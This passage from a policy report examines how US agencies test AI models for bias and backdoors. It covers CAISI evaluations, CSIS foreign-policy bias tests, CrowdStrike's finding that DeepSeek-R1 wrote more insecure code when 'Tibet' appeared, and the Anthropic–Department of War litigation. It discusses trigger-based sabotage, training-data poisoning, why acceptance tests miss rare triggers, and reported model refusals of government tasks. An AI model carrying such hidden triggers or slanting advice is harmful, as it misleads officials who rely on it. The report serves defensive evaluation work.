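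NIST announced the 2025 results in political terms. In the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios quotes a Republican congressman who hoped the report would build support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI openly says that it evaluated Chinese models because the president's AI Action Plan required it to. This framing is a good reason to judge the results by the methods rather than the rhetoric. But it doesn't account for a gap as large as 94 per cent against 8, and CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

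### CSIS on foreign-policy advice

None of CAISI's benchmarks tests what a model would advise a government to do. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tested this directly with the CFPD-Benchmark, which its researchers helped create. The model is given 400 international situations and chooses among possible responses to each. The researchers change which country is acting and compare the model's choices, much as in the paired test of border incidents.

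In April 2025 CSIS published *Hawkish AI? Uncovering DeepSeek's Foreign Policy Biases*, a test of DeepSeek's V3 model. The model tended to recommend more escalation than several of its competitors, especially when the country acting was Western, such as the United States, the United Kingdom or France. A minister in one of those countries who relied on it might therefore receive more aggressive advice than a Russian or Chinese minister in the same position.

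In the earlier CFPD study, seven other models, most of them American, often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. DeepSeek's pattern therefore doesn't prove that its Chinese developer built it to give China's rivals reckless advice. The pattern may come largely from the text that all these models learn from, which includes a great deal about Western military interventions.

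The cause matters less to the agency than the size of the effect on its own questions. The CSIS scenarios are short and offer a fixed choice of answers, whereas a ministry would attach documents and ask for a written brief. V3 is also an old model now. The study is most useful for its method, which an agency could repeat with its own cases.

### CrowdStrike on sensitive words and insecure code

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a result that looks much more like a backdoor. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 from its weights and asked it to write code, adding details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based. Without these details, 19 per cent of answers contained serious security flaws. When the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 per cent.

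The model also refused about 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some of these cases, it wrote a full plan in its intermediate reasoning before refusing.

The pattern fits the two-branch rule for a sleeper agent from the start of the report. When a word unrelated to the task appears in the prompt, the model's behaviour gets worse. The harm is insecure code, the same as in *Sleeper Agents*.

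However, the pattern can arise without anyone planning it. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have to train their models to respond unfavourably to certain subjects. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that the political training might have spread to unrelated work, as happened in experiments where training a model on one narrow bad habit made it behave badly elsewhere.

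The details fit that explanation better than sabotage. An attacker would want the backdoor to work reliably, but the word "Tibet" raised the rate of flawed code by only about eight percentage points. An attacker would also avoid trigger words that a suspicious tester would try first. These arguments are about likelihood and do not rule out intent. A small effect is easier to deny and could still do damage across millions of requests.

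An accidental side effect and a deliberate backdoor could produce identical answers, so more testing of the same kind would not distinguish them. Investigators would need evidence from training, such as the examples DeepSeek used to teach R1 about sensitive subjects. They could also compare R1 with the base model and with versions from different stages of training, if DeepSeek provided them. If the effect appeared along with the political training, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation. Finding that it came from examples pairing "Tibet" with flawed code would be strong evidence that it was deliberate.

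If certain words make a model's work worse, an agency should not use the model on material that contains them, even if it does not know the cause. To distinguish 27.2 per cent from 19 per cent at the usual standards, a tester needs only about 410 answers with the word and 410 without it. Choosing the words is harder. CrowdStrike knew which subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, and it could count security flaws. A ministry looking for a similar decline in political advice would have to rely on its graders to notice it.

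### The centre's mandate and its public reports

NIST's list of the centre's official tasks includes assessing "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI a nearly identical list when it created the centre in June 2025, so the task is not a response to the evaluations above.

The published evaluations may omit such a search for practical reasons. The weight scanners described earlier have been tested on models of up to 14 billion weights, while R1 and V3.1 have 671 billion. CAISI also works quickly. It completed its GLM-5.2 assessment about three weeks after the model's release, which leaves little time for an open-ended audit. Alternatively, CAISI or an intelligence agency may have searched for backdoors and kept the results secret.

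In June 2026 the government became more likely to keep its test results secret. An executive order of 2 June required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capability of advanced models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and sharing results with other agencies.

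In *CAISI Letter*, the Republican senator Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let the centre publish its research where possible. He pointed out that its work on DeepSeek had helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe models.

The pause was short for Chinese models. CAISI released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, the Kimi K3 results on 23 July and an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes no new assessment of an American model after the order. An agency considering an American model therefore has fewer recent public assessments from the centre to draw on than one considering a Chinese model.

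CAISI last published results on propaganda and censorship in December 2025, for Kimi K2 Thinking. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) complained to Lutnick that CAISI had stopped publishing such results, although the AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models for both. The June order cannot fully explain the change, because the V4 Pro evaluation in May had already omitted these tests.

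Khanna also pointed to the centre's unstable leadership. One director lost the post after four days in April 2026, and the next resigned in July after three months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre's management and choice of tests have both changed within a year, so an agency that relies on its results should check which tests each report includes.

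The centre changed its name in autumn 2026. It published the GLM-5.3 assessment as CAISI, but by 12 October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had asked officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes how one department applied the new wording to its emails, speeches and job titles. The centre still has the task of looking for backdoors, and a US agency considering a foreign model can ask whether the centre has searched that model for them and, if so, how.

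## Procurement rules and court records on how agencies accept models

Agencies rarely publish how they decide to put a model on their own networks, and CAISI's evaluations, which compare released models, do not cover that decision. Part of the process became public in 2026 because Anthropic sued the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, for excluding the company's Claude models as a "supply chain risk". The court papers describe how the department accepts a model for national security work and what each side thought could go wrong.

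### How the Department of War accepts a model

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the process in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* of 27 August 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners.

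Anthropic supplies the finished model to the department or to one of its main contractors and has no further role in deployment. It cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model's weights stay the same however long the department uses it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model, which replaces the old one completely.

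Outside cloud providers and the department test each new model's security and run their own evaluations before it goes into use. They give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, though it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

This arrangement gives the department good assurance that its model has not been swapped. The supplier has no access to the model, so it cannot quietly replace it, and the department can check a file hash to confirm that nobody else has. The department can also reuse its test questions, because Anthropic sees them only if they come up in the feedback.

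The record contains much less about how good the tests are. Nearly all of this account comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The declaration is probably accurate in what it covers, because the government did not dispute it and cited its description of the testing in the government's own brief. But Anthropic had an interest in making the tests sound thorough, and it does not run them. The order's account gives no number of prompts, pass mark or example of a model that failed, and it mentions no search of the weights for triggers. The department may do more in secret, but the record describes a question-and-answer test, which would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

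Comparing a new model with a baseline is a good way to find a sudden change. If testers collect 1,000 answers to closely balanced cases from each of the old and new versions, they can reliably detect a shift of about six percentage points in how often the model recommends the harsher option, but a two-point shift would usually pass. If the baseline is always the previous version, five such shifts could move the advice by ten points without anyone noticing. The department can guard against this by also comparing every later version with the saved answers of the first version it approved. The human responses help too, as long as the same analysts have not been reading the model's advice every day in the meantime.

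A test result also applies only to the version tested. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The CDC was using the commercial model, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov. An agency that had read only the results for Claude Gov would not have expected those refusals. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

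### What the department feared

The dispute began because the department wanted contract terms that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk.

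Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's technical case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. He described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile company and warned that the model might hold "hidden biases or backdoors". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data.

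The undisputed facts resolve some of this, because a static model does not drift and Anthropic cannot disable a model it cannot reach. In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is often a hidden way into a running system, and Judge Lin used the word in this sense when she wrote that Anthropic had no backdoor access to its deployed technology. The facts address that kind of backdoor but not one planted in training, which needs no connection to the supplier. Its trigger can arrive in a document that an analyst gives the model, so a model on a sealed network could still have such a backdoor.

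The government later moved towards this second meaning. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer the government was arguing that live access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. Judge Lin treated the change as evidence that the department had come up with its reasons after making its decision.

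The later argument is still technically stronger. The department tests every new version before approving it, so a poisoned version would do harm only if the tests missed it, and the experiments with planted flaws show that this can happen. However, the department's administrative record did not cover its testing or explain why the tests would fail to find hidden biases. Judge Lin came close to making the point when she observed that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection.

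That observation counted against the department because it applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing it with a competitor's would leave the department with the same technical problem.

### Trust in the supplier

After the concession, the government's only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was its claim that it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models. The government cited Anthropic's public criticism and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

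Trust in a supplier matters when tests are weak. Suppose an agency's checks miss nine out of ten hidden flaws and never raise a false alarm. If the agency initially sees a 1 per cent chance that the supplier has planted a flaw, a clean result lowers that estimate to about 0.9 per cent. An initial estimate of 20 per cent falls only to about 18 per cent. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the agency's opinion of the supplier before testing, so the department was right to ask about Anthropic's intentions.

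The department's evidence about Anthropic's intentions was weak. A supplier planning sabotage could have signed the "all lawful uses" clause and said nothing, whereas Anthropic argued openly and lost the business. A company with strong moral views about how the military uses its product arguably has a motive to interfere that a purely commercial supplier lacks. That would justify closer scrutiny, but it is far from enough reason to expect sabotage. Judge Lin found that the government had not explained how it got from grounds for scrutiny to an expectation of sabotage.

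The department's behaviour also suggests that it was not very worried. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had cleared Anthropic after 18 months of vetting, and the department had identified no supply chain risk before March 2026. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In April, according to news reports cited in the order, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

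The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was also negotiating the contract. An agency that wants its assessment of a supplier to be credible should assign it to someone who is not negotiating with that supplier.

### Two courts and two statutes

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It won one case and lost the other.

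| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, one judge | 25 September 2026, two judges to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Actions covered | Sabotage, malicious functions and other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction and other manipulation |
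| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had not seriously considered milder measures. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She said the department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

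The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the broader 2018 law. Judge Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

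Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives more of the court's reasoning. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the legal definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no back door or "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

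An agency that freezes a model can keep using the version it tested for as long as it likes, but that version will gradually fall behind newer models and lack information about recent events. When the agency eventually wants a replacement, its earlier tests will have been run on a different model.

The majority's other concern, that Claude might refuse a task, is easier to test. If Claude refuses none of a large random sample of the department's real prompts, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its refusal rate. The test would be weaker evidence about kinds of operation that the department has never asked Claude to help with, which were part of the majority's concern. The two courts also described different kinds of restriction. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare was in the contract, and according to the California order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. The refusals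 came from the model's training or from safeguards around it. An agency should ask a supplier for a list of the contractual restrictions and a list of what the model or its safeguards will refuse, then test whether the model behaves as the second list describes.

Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law covers only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

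Her distinction also matters when checking a model. An agency has to know about a restriction before it can test it, negotiate over it or choose a different product because of it. The majority's reading puts declared and hidden restrictions in the same legal category. That could give suppliers a reason to disclose less about what they train their models to refuse, which would make acceptance testing harder.

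Neither court found a backdoor in Claude. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the 2018 law allows the department to act on its uncertainty, and the California court ruled that the evidence did not meet the narrower definition in section 3252. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about section 3252.

The two decisions drew criticism from opposite sides. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief supporting the department, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the California ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a technology industry association, calls the D.C. Circuit's ruling troubling and says that it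 leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

At the oral argument in May, Anthropic's lawyer had said that the government can just not buy a model that does not meet its needs, as reported in Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The department said this would not deal with Claude inside contractors' products. The majority allowed the department to make a "clean break" instead of investigating every use by every main contractor. An agency that wants to avoid this choice needs a list of the models inside the products it buys, which few ordinary software contracts would provide.

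On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's summary and docket, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, last updated on 16 November, lists no decision on the petition. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The appeal in the California case was still open at the Ninth Circuit in October, according to Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Until one of these courts rules, the designation under the 2018 law stands and the one under section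 3252 does not.

### Security clearance and FedRAMP

Anthropic passed two standard government checks before the dispute. Neither was designed to find a flaw inside a model.

A facility security clearance allows a company to work on classified projects. Anthropic received one at the Top Secret level. The vetting covers the company, including who owns and controls it and how it protects secrets. This is relevant to two of the routes of compromise, because a foreign owner could pressure a developer and poor internal security makes it easier for an insider to compromise the model. But the vetting does not test the model's advice, and even an honest, careful company with a clearance can train on public documents that an outsider has poisoned.

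The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services. Assessors check security controls such as encryption, access rights, logging and incident response plans, and other agencies can then rely on the result. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5. The California order describes these as the highest levels of cloud certification for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. Classified work needs separate approval.

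FedRAMP's controls help stop intruders from reading an agency's prompts or replacing the model on the server. If a ministry's reports on a border dispute leaked from a badly protected cloud service, the quality of the advice would hardly matter. But the controls protect whatever model the supplier installs, so a service could meet all of them while running a model that consistently favours one side of the dispute.

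A vendor that calls a model "FedRAMP High authorised" in a sales presentation is therefore making a claim about the service. The agency should ask which model versions the authorisation covers and whether anyone has tested their answers. It should also not assume that a clearance settles the question of trust permanently, because Anthropic went from cleared to excluded without any published finding that its security had worsened.

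### Testing at the point of purchase

The General Services Administration (GSA) buys technology for many US agencies. In August 2025 it agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government. GSA also has an agreement with CAISI on testing AI models at procurement. Because CAISI tests how models behave, this agreement could fill part of the gap left by clearance and FedRAMP.

Small agencies benefit from central testing because CAISI has staff and private benchmarks that most agencies lack. If 40 agencies each want to know whether a model is easy to hijack, one careful test serves them better than 40 rushed ones. A central tester may also negotiate access to weights more easily, because a supplier has more to lose by refusing GSA than by refusing one small office.

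But the central test would be less useful for advice, because CAISI cannot know which disputes, ministers and file formats matter to every buyer. A model could do well in a general test of political bias and still favour one side in a border dispute that the testers didn't ask about. Each agency would still need to test the model with its own questions, and it should ask for the central results in enough detail to see what they cover.

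Central buying can also speed up a change of supplier, which carries a different risk. On the day of the president's order, GSA told agencies that its USAi platform would immediately suspend all Anthropic models. By the end of the following week, the Treasury no longer had any Anthropic models available. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract.

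A week is too short for the kind of acceptance test described earlier. An agency that depends on a single model may therefore have to choose between working without one and trusting a replacement it has barely tested. It could avoid this by running the full test on a second supplier's model in advance. That model would also be useful for comparison in the meantime.

The government also finalised a voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026 but has not published it. Suppliers can decline to take part. If a supplier does take part, an agency that has not seen the text cannot tell whether the supplier allowed a thorough inspection of its model's weights or only answered some questions. The government has good reason to keep the test questions secret, but it could publish the general categories of test and the level of access testers receive.

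Until it does, an agency will get more from its own contract than from a supplier's statement that it follows the framework. Useful terms would include the right to keep an approved version, notice before any change, access to the weights during acceptance testing, and a list of the restrictions the supplier has trained into the model. The Anthropic dispute suggests settling these terms before staff rely on the model, while either side can still withdraw easily.

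### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

A bill from Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would make some checks mandatory. It calls for recertification every 90 days, notice of incidents within 72 hours, and reports on access to model weights.

The reports on access are aimed at theft and tampering. Anyone who can copy a model's weights can search them for weaknesses, and anyone who can change them can plant a backdoor. A record of who had access would help investigators after an incident and might discourage an insider. It would be less useful against a dishonest developer's own executives and would contain nothing about outsiders who poison public documents.

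If recertification is only a signed statement that nothing has changed, it would add little for an agency that already checks file hashes. A new round of testing would add much more, since it could cover recent events and use newly published methods of finding triggers. A ministry that summarises 300 reports a week would produce nearly 3,900 summaries in the ninety days between certifications. If a supplier replaced the model the day after certification, most of those would come from an uncertified version, unless each new version had to be tested before use, as it does at the Department of War.

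The 72-hour rule would help an agency limit the damage from a known incident. In three days the same ministry would produce about 130 summaries, few enough for staff to find and review. But the rule helps only once somebody has discovered the problem. A subtle slant might go unnoticed for a year, leaving more than 15,000 summaries to review. Agencies should keep every prompt and answer, along with the model version that produced it, so they can identify which advice to reconsider.

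### A comparison with Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on individual staff to verify AI-generated information. The evidence for this comes from a freedom of information request about policy documents, so it does not show that the ministry accepts models without testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models from many developers.

The British check happens after the model has answered, while the American check in the court record happens before the model goes into use. They catch different errors. An officer can spot an invented fact in a single summary, but a slight bias shows up only across many answers, which an acceptance test can collect.

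Suppose 50 officers share the work of checking 300 summaries a week. Each would see about six a week, or roughly 300 a year. Detecting a five-point difference in how the model treats two states would require about 1,570 independent answers about each state, more than any one officer would see in several years. If the ministry kept all the summaries together, and half dealt with each state, it would have enough in less than 11 weeks. The analysts would still have to work out whether the two states had simply behaved differently, because real incidents differ in ways that a paired test would control for.
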